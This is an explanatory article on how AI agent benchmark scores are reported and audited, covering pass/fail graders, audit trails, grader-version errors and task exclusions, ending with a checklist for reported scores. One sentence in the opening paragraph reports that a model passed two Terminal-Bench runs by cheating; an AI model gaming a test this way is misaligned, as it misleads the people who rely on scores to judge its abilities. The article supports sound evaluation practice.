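Some graders measure performance but report only whether the agent passed. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, requires agents to speed up a database query, but the grader records only whether the result is fast enough. Dong and colleagues reran 13 such tasks and printed the measurements. On one, three models passed every run, but Claude Opus 5's typical solution ran 10.9 times as fast as the starting version, while the other two models' typical solutions ran 1.3 times as fast. The measurements also helped show that another model had passed two runs by cheating.

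### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, anything the tests require that the instructions don't mention, and what the designers did to prevent leaks. It would also state the remaining uncertainty and give a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

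He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE without describing the test's tasks or how anyone had vetted them. A full public record could reveal a private test's contents, but an independent auditor could inspect the tasks and publish only the findings.

Errors can enter when someone runs or regrades a benchmark, so auditing the benchmark itself is not enough. Liu regraded saved runs from τ²-bench with a newer version of its grader. The newer version failed to recognise one type of agent and rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still finished and printed a result. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the grader produced it.

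Scores on the same benchmark can even be based on different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 did not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI expects its exclusions to have little effect, but readers need to know about them to compare the scores.

A reported score should include:

- the model, harness, computing resources and internet access
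- the number of tasks, with reasons for any exclusions
- the number of runs per task, the average score and its uncertainty
- how many versions of the agent the developers tried on the test
- the grader's version and the share of runs it checked
- the findings of any audit, log review or second grading
- results on altered or new tasks, with a control for difficulty
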